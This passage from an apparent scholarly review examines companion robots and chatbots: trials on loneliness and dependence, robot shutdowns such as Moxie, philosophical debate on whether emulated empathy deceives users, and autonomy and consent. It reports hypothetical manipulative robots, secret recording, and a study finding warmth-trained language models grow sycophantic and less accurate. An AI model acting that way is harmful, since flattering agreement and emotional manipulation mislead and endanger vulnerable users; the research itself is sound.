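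People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, lists the trial's preregistered questions, which concerned the effects of voice and topic. For the same amount of use, people who spoke with the chatbot were less dependent on it than people who typed, and those who heard the engaging voice were the least dependent. These advantages faded among heavier users. Dependence was low overall, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots make people more or less lonely than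 they would otherwise be.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm, humorous and ready to claim feelings. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation.

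At first, people rated warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. People also became sadder about parting from the chatbot over time, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, because the warmest one put some people off. A month of conversation with a warmer chatbot brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

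Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics. The pattern is a warning sign but falls short of emotional dependence as defined here, because a person can show it without having trouble cutting down or seeing other parts of their life suffer.

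A trial from the summer of 2026 resembles the Qrobot trial more closely. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 such services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported meeting people in person more often. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. General well-being and mood did not change significantly during the two weeks.

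Most of these people had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues instead, for a recipe for example. A machine may displace people simply by being useful, which matters for home robots that answer questions and give reminders. The effect was small, though, and the participants knew which group they were in. All of them had agreed to be paid to give up AI. About 26 percent of the one-day group and 14 percent of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey. Of those who finished in the two-week group, 81 percent had kept fully to the ban.

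Other results conflict. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the chatbot service Character.AI for about a year and linked AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. That study was not an experiment, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

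### What the chatbot trials imply for robots

Some home social robots use the same kind of language model as chatbots. If a chatbot that claims to have feelings makes people want it more while they enjoy it less, a robot that talks the same way could plausibly do so too. But nobody can estimate the size of that effect from these trials. A robot can offer touch and start a conversation when its owner walks into the room, but it usually stays at home when the owner goes out, whereas a chatbot is available wherever there is a phone.

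A more lifelike machine does not necessarily make people more dependent on it. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used voice were less dependent than people who used text at the same level of use, although the voices were more lifelike. A robot's body might work differently from a voice, so only a trial that compares the same conversational software with and without a robot could show whether a body increases dependence.

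These trials also recruited adults from the general population, while companies sell many robots for young children and for older people who live alone. Someone who has few visitors has less human contact for a robot to displace, and in the BOCCO emo trial, older people's contact with friends and relatives did not change. But young children are still learning to get along with others, so they may lose more if a robot replaces practice with people.

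### Exploitation

People may confide in a machine before they are much attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, while other signs of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. A robot with a camera and microphones also picks up things nobody chose to tell it. The Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, a privacy review of a talking robot for children, quotes a warning that Moxie may record anyone in range, including family members and visitors. Moxie's conversations also passed through OpenAI, although its maker, Embodied, said OpenAI and Google stored none of the information.

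Riek and Howard expected robots to become sales agents, and they doubted that consent would protect customers who had no other way to get a service. In their view, responsibility for managing the risk then shifts towards the people who design and deploy the robot. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) describes a hypothetical robot that says it loves its owner and then asks her to buy it brothers and sisters. Dog owners also spend money out of affection, but this robot would be using its owner's affection to make sales for a company.

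Both works warn about what companies could do, but neither reports an actual case. An outside researcher could look for one by comparing what owners buy or reveal when a robot appeals to their emotions with what they buy or reveal when it asks plainly. Without such tests, the public has to rely on companies' descriptions of their own products.

### When a robot's service ends

Riek and Howard warned about loss in research projects, but companies also withdraw robots from people who have bonded with them, usually without a plan to help those people.

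Jibo was a talking home robot that danced, apologised and seemed to get nervous. When its makers closed its online services in 2019, it told owners that the servers "that let me do what I do" would soon be turned off. It thanked them for having it around and performed a last dance. Other robot companies closed around the same time. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* notes that some people blamed Jibo's high price for its failure, but Anki also failed, even though it sold a robot for about $250 and had reportedly raised more than $180 million.

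Embodied closed in December 2024. It had sold Moxie, a robot especially for children with social and emotional difficulties, for about $800. The OECD's *Embodied Shutdown Bricks Moxie AI Robots, Families Suffer* (2024) lists the closure in a database of AI incidents. Embodied explained in its *Closing FAQs* that a lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute and that Moxie, which could do nothing without the company's servers, would probably stop working "within days". Embodied offered no refunds, though it hoped to give priority to purchases from the last 30 days if it found a buyer for the company or its assets. It also provided a letter to help parents explain the news to their children.

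Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that the company's home pages did not mention the closure and that the shop there listed Moxie only as sold out. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a video in which an owner tells Moxie she loves it. The robot replies that it loves her too and asks whether she wants to share a special memory before they say goodbye.

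In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) analysed Embodied's public messages and users' online reactions. They point out that companies carefully design a customer's first days with a social robot to create a bond but give much less thought to the last ones. Because Embodied had no structured plan for ending the relationship, parents had to deal with their children's feelings and the technical problems.

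Adults grieve for robots too, and some Aibo owners held funerals for theirs after Sony ended its support. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats such endings as a distinct source of harm and adds that a software update can feel like a loss if it changes a companion's character enough. The funerals show that some owners cared deeply about their robots, but not how many did or how long they grieved. A funeral may also be a healthy way to cope with a loss.

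Losing a robot is probably easier when the family decides how and when its role changes. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) revisited 19 Toronto-area families four years after the families took part in a study of Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud. The children were now 7 to 10 and no longer needed its help, but 18 families still had the robot, and the other had given it to a cousin's child. Most used it much less than in the first year. Some played music on it or let younger siblings use it, and many kept it as a reminder of how their child had learned to read.

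Twelve of the 19 families described an emotional bond with Luka. When one robot's battery ran out, a nine-year-old boy cried that the family had killed it, and his parents have kept it charged ever since. So a child can outgrow a robot's lessons and still be distressed when it seems to die. These families had all bought the robot themselves and agreed to be interviewed years later, so they may have been fonder of it than most families.

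### What a maker owes its customers

A company that sells a robot as a companion encourages the attachment that makes losing it painful. It therefore owes its customers more when the service ends than the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner does, even if some owners love their vacuum cleaners. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) describes a survey of 72 Americans about Moxie's closure. Participants wanted companion robot companies to manage their finances soundly and build robots that could keep working if the company closed. They also held parents ultimately responsible for managing a child's attachment. Although parents can limit how much a child uses a robot, they depend on the company to keep its servers running.

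A maker should at least give families notice before ending a robot's service. Embodied's terms allowed it to end the service at any time without warning, and it described its announcement as a courtesy. A few days is very little time to prepare a young child. A definite date may also help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for users of AI companions, found that people who had ended the relationship themselves had more closure. Those who thought a change might be reversible could get stuck trying repeatedly to undo it. Embodied gave no exact date and said it was still looking for a way to keep Moxie going. That was presumably honest, but it left families unsure whether to say goodbye.

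Notice is hardest to get when a company is running out of money, because announcing a possible closure could drive away the customers and investors who might save it. A maker can reduce this problem by designing the robot so that some basic functions work offline. The child would lose open-ended conversation but still have a robot that plays stored stories and songs and reacts to touch. The hardware might cost more, and the company would have to plan for this before launch.

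Releasing a robot's software can restore more of what was lost. Embodied first told customers that Moxie could not run locally, but it later published OpenMoxie, which let families run the robot from their own homes. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners had to install an update and set up the new software before the company's servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. The company offered no technical support and referred people with questions to an online forum. OpenMoxie mainly helped families with the skills to use it. Embodied also gave no guarantee that the software was secure, a serious gap for a device with a camera and microphone in a child's room.

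Embodied said it would delete personal data if it dissolved, but that if someone bought the company, the new owner would receive the data and decide how to use them. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) recommends that makers plan how to delete or archive both user data and what the robot has learned from those data, respect withdrawn consent and support attached users. These aims can conflict, because a robot's memories of a family are private information and also part of what makes it their robot. The maker could resolve much of this conflict by giving the family a usable copy of the memories and then deleting its own.

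A bankrupt company may be unable to do any of this, so companies would have to prepare while they still had money, for example by setting aside funds for a few months of service and depositing their software with a third party. Such duties would raise prices and might keep some small companies out of the market. But several makers of home robots have already closed, and customers now bear the risk of a closure, often without knowing it.

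### Pets, teddy bears and fictional characters

People love dogs, old teddy bears and characters in novels, and we usually consider these attachments normal and often good. This comparison is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a bond with a robot is harmful in itself. It also weakens the argument that attachment is harmful because it can end in grief. Most people who mourn a dog do not conclude that they should never have had one, and years of company may be worth some sadness.

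Zhao and McEwen compare Luka to what psychologists call a transitional object, such as a blanket that comforts a young child during separation from a parent. Children usually outgrow their need for such objects but may keep them for years. One girl in the study left Luka on a shelf with her special toys and said she liked knowing they were there. The fact that Luka is a robot seems a poor reason to call this bond harmful.

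The comparison with dogs and teddy bears is weaker for robots that converse and depend on a company. A dog, unlike a robot, has feelings and needs of its own. A manufacturer can change a robot's character overnight, and the robot can stop working if an investor withdraws. Children have to make up a teddy bear's side of the conversation, whereas a talking robot does this for them.

Fictional characters are a closer match, because people have long formed one-sided bonds with them and companies have profited from those bonds. In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) accept that children have bonded with toys and media characters for generations, but argue that AI products are different because they respond. A child's bond with a robot is still one-sided, but the robot can base its replies on what that child said yesterday. Unlike a cartoon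 character that advertises a toy to millions of children at once, a robot could address one child by name and promote the toy after a bad day at school.

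## Does a robot that shows empathy deceive its user?

A robot's show of empathy is deceptive only if it convinces the user that the robot has feelings. A user who enjoys the robot as a clever machine is not deceived in this way, although she may still be wrong about what it records or how good its advice is. Philosophers disagree about how often shows of empathy create false beliefs, and about whether it matters when they do.

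### How a robot emulates empathy

To emulate empathy, a robot has to sense a person's face, voice and words, infer from them how the person feels, choose a response, and express it through speech, facial movement and gesture. Each step can fail. Suppose a woman comes home from a friend's funeral and tells her robot that it was a lovely service.

The robot may not see or hear its user clearly. Its camera may catch only her profile, and its microphone may pick up the television. Some illnesses also weaken the outward signs of emotion. Parkinson's disease, for instance, can stiffen a person's face so that she looks blank whatever she feels.

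Next, the robot has to infer how she feels. Her words are positive and she may be smiling out of politeness, so software that relies on her words or her smile will classify her as happy. Tears are no easier to interpret, since they can come from grief, relief or eye irritation. Data about where she had been would help, but the robot would then have to collect more information about her life.

Even if the robot infers her mood correctly, that doesn't determine what would help her. She may want to talk about her friend, phone her sister or sit quietly. If the robot runs on a language model, as chatbots do, the model may infer her mood and choose the reply in a single step. In that case, its training affects how it responds to someone who sounds sad.

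Finally, the robot has to express its response. Sympathetic words lose their effect if they come after a long pause, in a cheerful voice. The user must also read the robot correctly. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes how Sony's Aibo showed six "emotions" by wagging its tail, moving its body and changing the colour and shape of its eyes. These displays depended on the robot's programmed drives and on how its owner treated it. An Aibo that looked sad was therefore displaying its own simulated mood, and had not necessarily detected sadness in its owner.

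Small error rates compound over the four steps. If each step independently succeeded 90 percent of the time, the robot would get all four right only about 66 percent of the time.

### What "over 90 percent accuracy" means

UBTech's 90 percent figure for the U1, which covers more than 20 emotions, concerns only sensing and inference, and China Daily reported it without describing any test. If the company used equal numbers of examples of each emotion, 90 percent would be impressive, because random guesses would be right about 5 percent of the time. But if most of the examples were neutral faces, software could score well by nearly always answering "neutral". The robot could also average 90 percent and still do poorly on particular emotions. Confusing amusement with delight does little harm, but a robot that mistakes grief for tiredness may fail its owner when she most needs it.

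The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on how developers determined the correct emotion. They can ask actors to pose emotions, ask observers to label recordings, or ask the people in the recordings how they felt. If observers supplied the labels, 90 percent accuracy means the system agreed with them 90 percent of the time, and they may have been wrong. Results from young actors in a studio also may not hold for an 85-year-old in a dim kitchen.

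Even if the 90 percent accuracy figure is correct, it can mislead when an emotion is rare. Suppose a robot checks its owner's mood 1,000 times, and she is distressed during 50 of them. If it is right 90 percent of the time both when she is distressed and when she is not, it will detect 45 of the 50 cases but also raise 95 false alarms. About two thirds of its alarms will be wrong. An unneeded kind word is harmless, but repeatedly asking a contented woman what is wrong would annoy her, and alerting her daughter each time would be worse. To judge the U1, a buyer would need to know its accuracy for each emotion and its rate of false alarms in real homes.

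### Respecting feelings and appearing to share them

Abbo and colleagues use "empathy" for the principle that a robot should respect people's emotional needs, but the word also suggests sharing their feelings. A robot can respect those needs without pretending to share the feelings. When the woman returns from the funeral, it could turn down the music, postpone the evening quiz and offer to call her sister. If it instead said that it feels her loss too and then started the quiz, it would be claiming to share her feelings while showing little respect for what she needs.

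*Societal and Ethical Issues in HRI* (Wullenkord and Eyssel, 2020) describes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's argument that empathy between people arises partly because they recognise each other as equally vulnerable. A robot can break, but it cannot lose someone it loves, so a robot that acts vulnerable to win its user's empathy may also be deceiving the user about how vulnerable it is.

Whether a robot's empathetic reply deceives its user depends largely on the wording. "That sounds like a hard day" makes no claim about the robot. "I'm sorry to hear that" is a polite phrase that many people would not take literally from a machine. "I cried when you told me" is a false statement about the robot's inner life. Faces and gestures are harder to classify, because a drooping head can suggest sadness without stating anything.

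### The case against emotional robots

Sparrow wrote his paper when Sony was advertising Aibo as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". He was concerned with robot pets for lonely older people, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots feel nothing and only imitate emotion.
2. The main benefits of a robot pet, such as company and the sense of being loved, depend on the owner's mistaking it, consciously or not, for a real animal.
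3. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. They breach it when a delusion leads them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
4. Makers therefore act wrongly if they intend owners to become attached through such false beliefs, and may act wrongly if they merely foresee it.

Sparrow accepted that most owners know they have bought a machine, so he argued that their mistake lies in their subconscious beliefs. He thought the owner more foolish than unethical and directed his moral criticism at the makers. *In The Hands Of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), a later paper on robots in aged care, applies the same reasoning to people who feel that a robot cares for them.

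To show that happiness is not enough, Sparrow imagined connecting bedridden grandparents to a machine that convinced them they were going skiing and attending balls. He thought few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents came to prefer it. But this case is more extreme than most uses of a robot, because the grandparents lose touch with their real lives altogether, while the owner of a robot dog still knows where she is and who visits her. Sparrow did not object to robots as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top. He also said that his argument would no longer apply if a robot acquired a real personality.

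Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, offer a different argument, which does not rely on a duty to see the world accurately:

1. A robot deceives a person if its appearance or behaviour gives her a false belief, whether or not anyone intended this.
2. Some robots lead some people to believe that they feel, care or understand.
3. Such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society.
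4. It can do so in two ways. People who think a robot cares about them may neglect human relationships or confide in it too freely, and people who overestimate its understanding may trust it with decisions it cannot make.

Sharkey and Sharkey give two examples to support the claim that deception does not require intent. The viceroy butterfly deceives birds because it looks like the inedible monarch, though it intends nothing. Some people with dementia believe that an ordinary toy doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it, though the doll's designers never intended this. As an example of misplaced trust, they describe a robot that minds a child but cannot tell whether the child is picking up scissors to use in a craft project or to poke into a toaster.

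This argument is easier to defend than Sparrow's because it allows for harmless deceptions, such as those of a robot in a stage show. But it depends on evidence of harm, and Sharkey and Sharkey concede that much of what they fear for children is speculative. If a woman's belief that her robot loves her had no bad effects, they would have no reason to object, but Sparrow still would.

### Can a robot comfort someone who isn't mistaken?

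Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel reject the idea that people respond to a robot's emotional displays because they hold false beliefs. As the philosopher John Danaher summarises their view in *Robot Betrayal*, a sad or friendly face sets off an emotional reaction before the viewer decides what is going on behind it. If so, a soft robot could calm someone who knows exactly what it is, much as people cry at films without believing that the characters exist.

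Sparrow could reply that a person who feels loved, rather than just calm, must believe at some level that something loves her. This is more plausible but hard to test, because a subconscious belief that she sincerely denies could explain almost any result. The benefits trials have measured, such as somewhat less agitation or loneliness, do not obviously require such a belief. In the BOCCO emo trial, human operators wrote the robot's replies, so participants who felt that someone was paying attention to them were right.

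Tom Sorell and Heather Draper make a different objection, which Sharkey and Sharkey discuss. They hold that a design is deceptive only if someone intends it to create a false belief, such as that a robot seal is a real seal, and that the deception is wrong only if it serves the deceiver's own ends. By this standard, few makers of home robots deceive anyone. But a woman who wrongly thinks that her robot misses her will act on that belief whatever its designers intended. Their intentions affect how much to blame them more than whether she needs protection. If a company learns that its customers hold such a belief and leaves the design unchanged, it can no longer call the effect accidental.

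### Appearance and relationship

Coeckelbergh questions the contrast between what a robot is and how it appears. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, he divides the charge of deception into the claims that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be something it is not. He answers that a machine without consciousness cannot intend anything, and that its designers usually want people to communicate with it easily. Its emotions are artificial, but people don't object to the artificial emotions of a talking bear in a children's film.

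He addresses pretence through phenomenology, a philosophical tradition in which people only know things as they appear to them. A robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion in the living room, and he sees no obvious reason to call only the first appearance real. He therefore rejects Sparrow's premise that the affectionate owner is failing to see the world as it is. In his view, people should ask whether a robot's emotional responses suit the situation, not whether they are authentic. He adds that critics risk being paternalistic when they tell a contented owner that her experience is an illusion.

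*How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares such technologies to stage magic, an illusion that the designer and the user create together. Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for audiences who know something about robots, but think it is a poor fit for young children and people with cognitive impairments.

The account works well for an owner who is playing along, but less well when she has to make a decision. Suppose she turns down a week at her son's house because the robot would be lonely without her. Whether the robot would really suffer now matters, and its appearance as a companion misleads her about that. Coeckelbergh partly allows for such cases, accepting that if an owner is rejecting all human contact, it may be relevant to point out that the robot is only a machine. He also advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that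 provoke the charge of deception.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher thinks that critics have confused several things, and he distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the false signal is about:

- In *external state deception*, the robot misleads people about the world outside it. A medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell her treatment.
- In *superficial state deception*, it signals a feeling or capacity that it lacks.
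- In *hidden state deception*, it conceals a capacity that it has, such as a second camera.

Most of the debate about empathy concerns superficial states, and Danaher argues that a robot's signals of such states are usually not deceptive. He bases this on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. People can't observe another person's feelings directly, so they judge whether a partner loves them by how the partner behaves. Danaher thinks the same evidence should count for robots. If a robot consistently behaved in all the ways a caring companion would, its user would be entitled to treat its care as genuine. He thus rejects Sparrow's premise that a robot's emotions are mere imitation, or at least denies that anyone may assume this just because it is a robot. His claim is about evidence, and he takes no position on what feelings ultimately are.

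Ethical behaviourism allows people to doubt some of a robot's signals. Painted eyes are no evidence that a robot can see, and a robot that talks affectionately but acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. Many current robots would do poorly by Danaher's standard because they show only a few of the behaviours that people expect from someone who cares.

Another difficulty is that a robot's program is also evidence of whether it feels anything. If engineers programmed a robot to say "I missed you" whenever its owner had been out for four hours, they know it says so because of that rule, not because it missed her. Danaher argues that neither biology nor the lack of a brain should outweigh consistent behaviour. But knowledge of the program is a different kind of evidence, and for a simple script it seems much better than the behaviour. The case is less clear for a language model,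 since nobody wrote its sentences one by one. Still, these models learn from text that people wrote, so they would produce affectionate sentences whether or not they felt any affection.

Coggins (2025) opposes the idea of robot friendship on other grounds, arguing that friends have to communicate honestly about themselves and that a robot cannot. This objection would apply even to a robot that otherwise behaved flawlessly.

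### Deception for the user's own good

Other philosophers accept that robots deceive people but deny that this is always wrong. Danaher describes the position of Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who hold that speakers deceive when they break the norms of a conversation for a hidden purpose, and that a good enough purpose can justify the deception. They also note that ordinary politeness allows some evasion. Someone who dislikes a friend's poem can say that it must have taken a lot of work, and a robot without this skill would be hard to live with.

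Defenders of benevolent deception in care can cite placebos and white lies, which sometimes help the person they mislead, and the comfort that pet-like robots give some people with dementia. They reject Sparrow's premise that delusion is bad for someone even when it makes her happy. Like Sharkey and Sharkey, they judge deception by its effects, but they are more optimistic about what those effects will be.

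It is hard to say who should decide when a deception is kind. People used to lie to the dying for their own good, a practice that Sharkey and Sharkey describe as now uncommon. A company that sells companionship also has a financial interest in concluding that its customers are better off deceived. Danaher recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve, a question he names after Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes love letters on another man's behalf in a French play. Benevolent deception is easiest to defend when the person agreed to it beforehand, or when it is brief and easy to correct, and a robot that tells its owner every day that it loves her may meet neither condition.

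### Honest and dishonest anthropomorphism

Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017) proposed a principle of "honest anthropomorphism" in *Averting Robot Eyes*, an essay on home robots and privacy. Under this principle, a robot's human-like features should give people a correct idea of what it can do and what it is doing.

Suppose a man starts to undress and his robot turns its head away. Among people, this gesture means that the other person has stopped looking. The same is true of the robot if its only camera is in its eyes. But if another camera in its chest keeps recording, the gesture is deceptive, and the man is worse off than he would be with an ordinary camera on a shelf, because he would have been on his guard against the shelf camera.

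This is hidden state deception, the kind Danaher considers most serious. He argues that a robot designed or sold as a friend takes on a duty of loyalty to its user, so recording her secretly is a betrayal as well as an invasion of privacy. He also thinks that people who regard all human-robot relationships as fake cannot easily explain the betrayal. But a con man who pretends to be a widow's friend still betrays her, because she really trusted him. One can therefore condemn a companion robot's secret recordings as a betrayal without believing that the robot cares about anyone.

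Emulated empathy can mislead users in its own ways. A robot that tilts its head while a man talks about his debts looks like a discreet listener, but it may be sending his words and its estimate of his mood to a company. Designers can make some gestures honest by linking them to the sensors, so that closing the robot's eyes covers every lens and covering its ears switches off the microphones. A sad face is harder to make honest because, even if it accurately indicates that the software has classed the user as sad, few users would read it that way.

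### What older adults think

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, asked American adults how comfortable they would be with an extreme form of deception, in which they had dementia and their main supporter let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. Before asking this, the survey showed pictures of two talking robots, one of them ElliQ. The researchers sent it in June 2020 to the 2,434 members of an online research panel in Oregon and analysed answers from 825 people aged 25 to 88, with an average age of 64.

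| Answer | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 35.7% | 48.9% | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28.0% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.5% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 11.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Women were less comfortable with the idea than men, and people who felt confident with computers were more comfortable than others. Those who reported memory problems did not differ significantly from the rest. Most people doubted that a talking companion would make them feel less lonely, including 76 percent of those aged 65 and over.

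People raised privacy more often than any other issue in their written comments. Thirty-two wrote that robots could not or should not replace human experience, and one described artificial companions as "the illusion of intimacy without actual intimacy". Sixteen expected that they would not mind or would have no opinion if they had dementia.

The answers do not show what people think of emulated empathy in general, because someone may hate the thought of mistaking a robot for a human being and still be happy to feel that a robot is fond of her. The respondents were also imagining a robot, not living with one, none of them had dementia, and about 95 percent were white. Still, the survey is evidence against assuming that older people welcome such deception because it is meant kindly, and also against assuming that they all reject it, since more than a quarter of those aged 65 and over said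 they would be comfortable.

### Warmth and accuracy in language models

A sympathetic manner can also make a machine less truthful about the outside world. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed this in experiments with five language models, published as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They released an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, in July 2025.

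The researchers collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They told it to show empathy, reassure users, validate their feelings and use the tone of a trusted friend. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

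The original models answered between 4 and 35 percent of questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and by 4.9 points on general knowledge. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 10 on all four tasks. The gap between warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark to the question:

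| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated beliefs, whether or not they are right. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

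Further tests suggest that the warmth itself caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, the models stayed about as accurate as before or improved. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

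The results do not show that every kind of warmth has this effect. The instructions included validation, so the models may have learned to agree with people as well as to sound kind. A good nurse can be warm while telling a patient that he is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, but leave open whether this would work. All five models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the effect could be smaller or larger in a robot sold today.

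These findings matter for robots that speak through language models, although nobody in the experiments talked to a robot. A company that makes a companion robot has obvious reasons to make it warm, and people who buy one for comfort are probably sad more often than most. A robot that becomes warmer whenever it detects sadness will do so when the warm models made the most extra mistakes.

Suppose the woman who came home from the funeral tells her robot that she has felt low all week and has stopped taking her heart tablets, which she thinks do nothing. A reply that agreed with her might sound caring, but it would not respect her need for correct information as well as comfort. In Danaher's terms, the robot would be misleading her about the external world, and she could come to harm even if she had never believed that it had feelings. To find such errors before a robot goes on sale, its maker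 would have to test the finished product, with its warm personality switched on, using questions that sad or mistaken users are likely to ask.

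## What does respect for a user's autonomy require?

A robot respects its user's autonomy if it leaves her able to decide and act according to her own informed wishes. In a home, this means that she understands what the robot is and does, it does not manipulate her, she can refuse, stop or leave it, and it supports her own longer-term aims. A robot can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another.

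Understanding does not require technical knowledge. A man who tells his robot about his daughter's divorce needs to know whether a recording leaves the house and whether his daughter could ever read a summary, but not how the speech recognition works.

Manipulation means influencing a choice by exploiting a weakness or hiding a purpose instead of offering a reason. If a robot tells its owner it is raining as she reaches for her coat, it gives her a reason to take an umbrella, but if it sighs because its maker wants longer conversations, it is manipulating her.

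A user's power to refuse or stop depends partly on how much effort it takes. A woman who wants a quiet dinner should be able to silence the robot with one word or one button, without explaining herself. A farewell message that delays her leaving weakens this power even if the off switch works, and so does a contract that is hard to cancel, even if she has a legal right to end it.

Supporting a user's longer-term aims can conflict with obeying their requests. Suppose a man recovering from a hip operation wants to walk to his allotment again by spring. A robot that fetches everything he asks for may leave him too weak for the walk. But the aim has to be his own, because a robot that pursues an aim his insurer chose and he never agreed to is working for the insurer.

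A person can be autonomous while relying on others. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) distinguish autonomy from independence, which is the ability to act on one's choices without anyone else's permission, help or money. For example, a woman who cannot lift a kettle can still decide when she wants tea.

### Informed consent and instinct

The obvious way to protect autonomy is to tell people the truth about the robot. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that this is enough. They are computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

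1. Social robots work by giving cues, such as a smile or a steady gaze, that people respond to by instinct.
2. Knowing that no feeling lies behind a cue does not reliably stop the response.
3. Informed consent requires people to understand the relevant facts and to be able to use them when they decide.
4. So even a well-informed user may be unable to give meaningful consent.

Good evidence supports the first step. Infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and adults see intentions even in a moving stick. Physical presence also seems to strengthen the response. In studies that Berzuk and colleagues cite, people gave a robot in the room more personal space than a character on a screen, and complied more with its requests.

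The second step matters most, and the evidence for it is thinner. In one experiment, researchers told people they could stop a dull task at any time, yet almost half obeyed when a robot prodded them to continue. Some said they obeyed because they thought a robot could not respond to anything unexpected. They were making allowances for a machine, not mistaking it for a person, which suggests that people can comply with a robot both because it exerts social pressure and because it seems unintelligent.

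Other studies that Berzuk and colleagues cite do not test whether knowledge protects people. In one, a robot got passers-by to help it for nearly 30 percent longer by matching its script to their cultural background, but the passers-by presumably did not know about the technique. In another, people revealed more about themselves after a computer, not a robot, had shared its own "secrets".

Berzuk and colleagues then apply several legal ideas about consent. They write from a Canadian perspective but also draw on British and American law.

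| Legal idea | What it involves | The difficulty with social robots |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of minds | Both parties to a contract understand the essentials of what they are agreeing to | Users may misjudge what the robot can do, and cannot reason or bargain with it |
| Mistaken identity | Courts presume that people who deal face to face know whom they are dealing with | A robot is physically present, but its looks do not reveal its sensors or software |
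| Affirmative duties | A business that profits from a risk must take steps to protect its customers | Makers may profit from sociable designs that lower people's guard |
| Informed consent | Doctors and researchers must explain risks so that people understand them | The technology may be hard to grasp even after a full explanation |
| Vulnerability | The law gives extra protection to certain groups, such as children | A robot's design can make an otherwise capable adult vulnerable |
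| Take-it-or-leave-it contracts | Customers must accept the company's terms or go without, and courts seldom interfere | A parent who believes a child needs the robot has little real choice |

This does not mean that contracts to buy robots are invalid. Courts mostly reserve the strict standard of informed consent for medicine and research, and Berzuk and colleagues use it to think about ethics. Their argument best fits the affirmative duties of businesses. For example, a bar has to look after a drunk customer even though he knows what alcohol does, because the bar profits from his drinking and the alcohol weakens his judgement. If knowledge protects people just as poorly against a robot's social cues, the robot's maker should not escape responsibility because the owner read a disclosure.

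Berzuk and colleagues propose two design goals. The first is congruence, a match between a robot's apparent and real abilities, which is close to the "honest anthropomorphism" of Kaminski and colleagues. The second is to preserve people's ability to make their own decisions, above all whether to interact with the robot.

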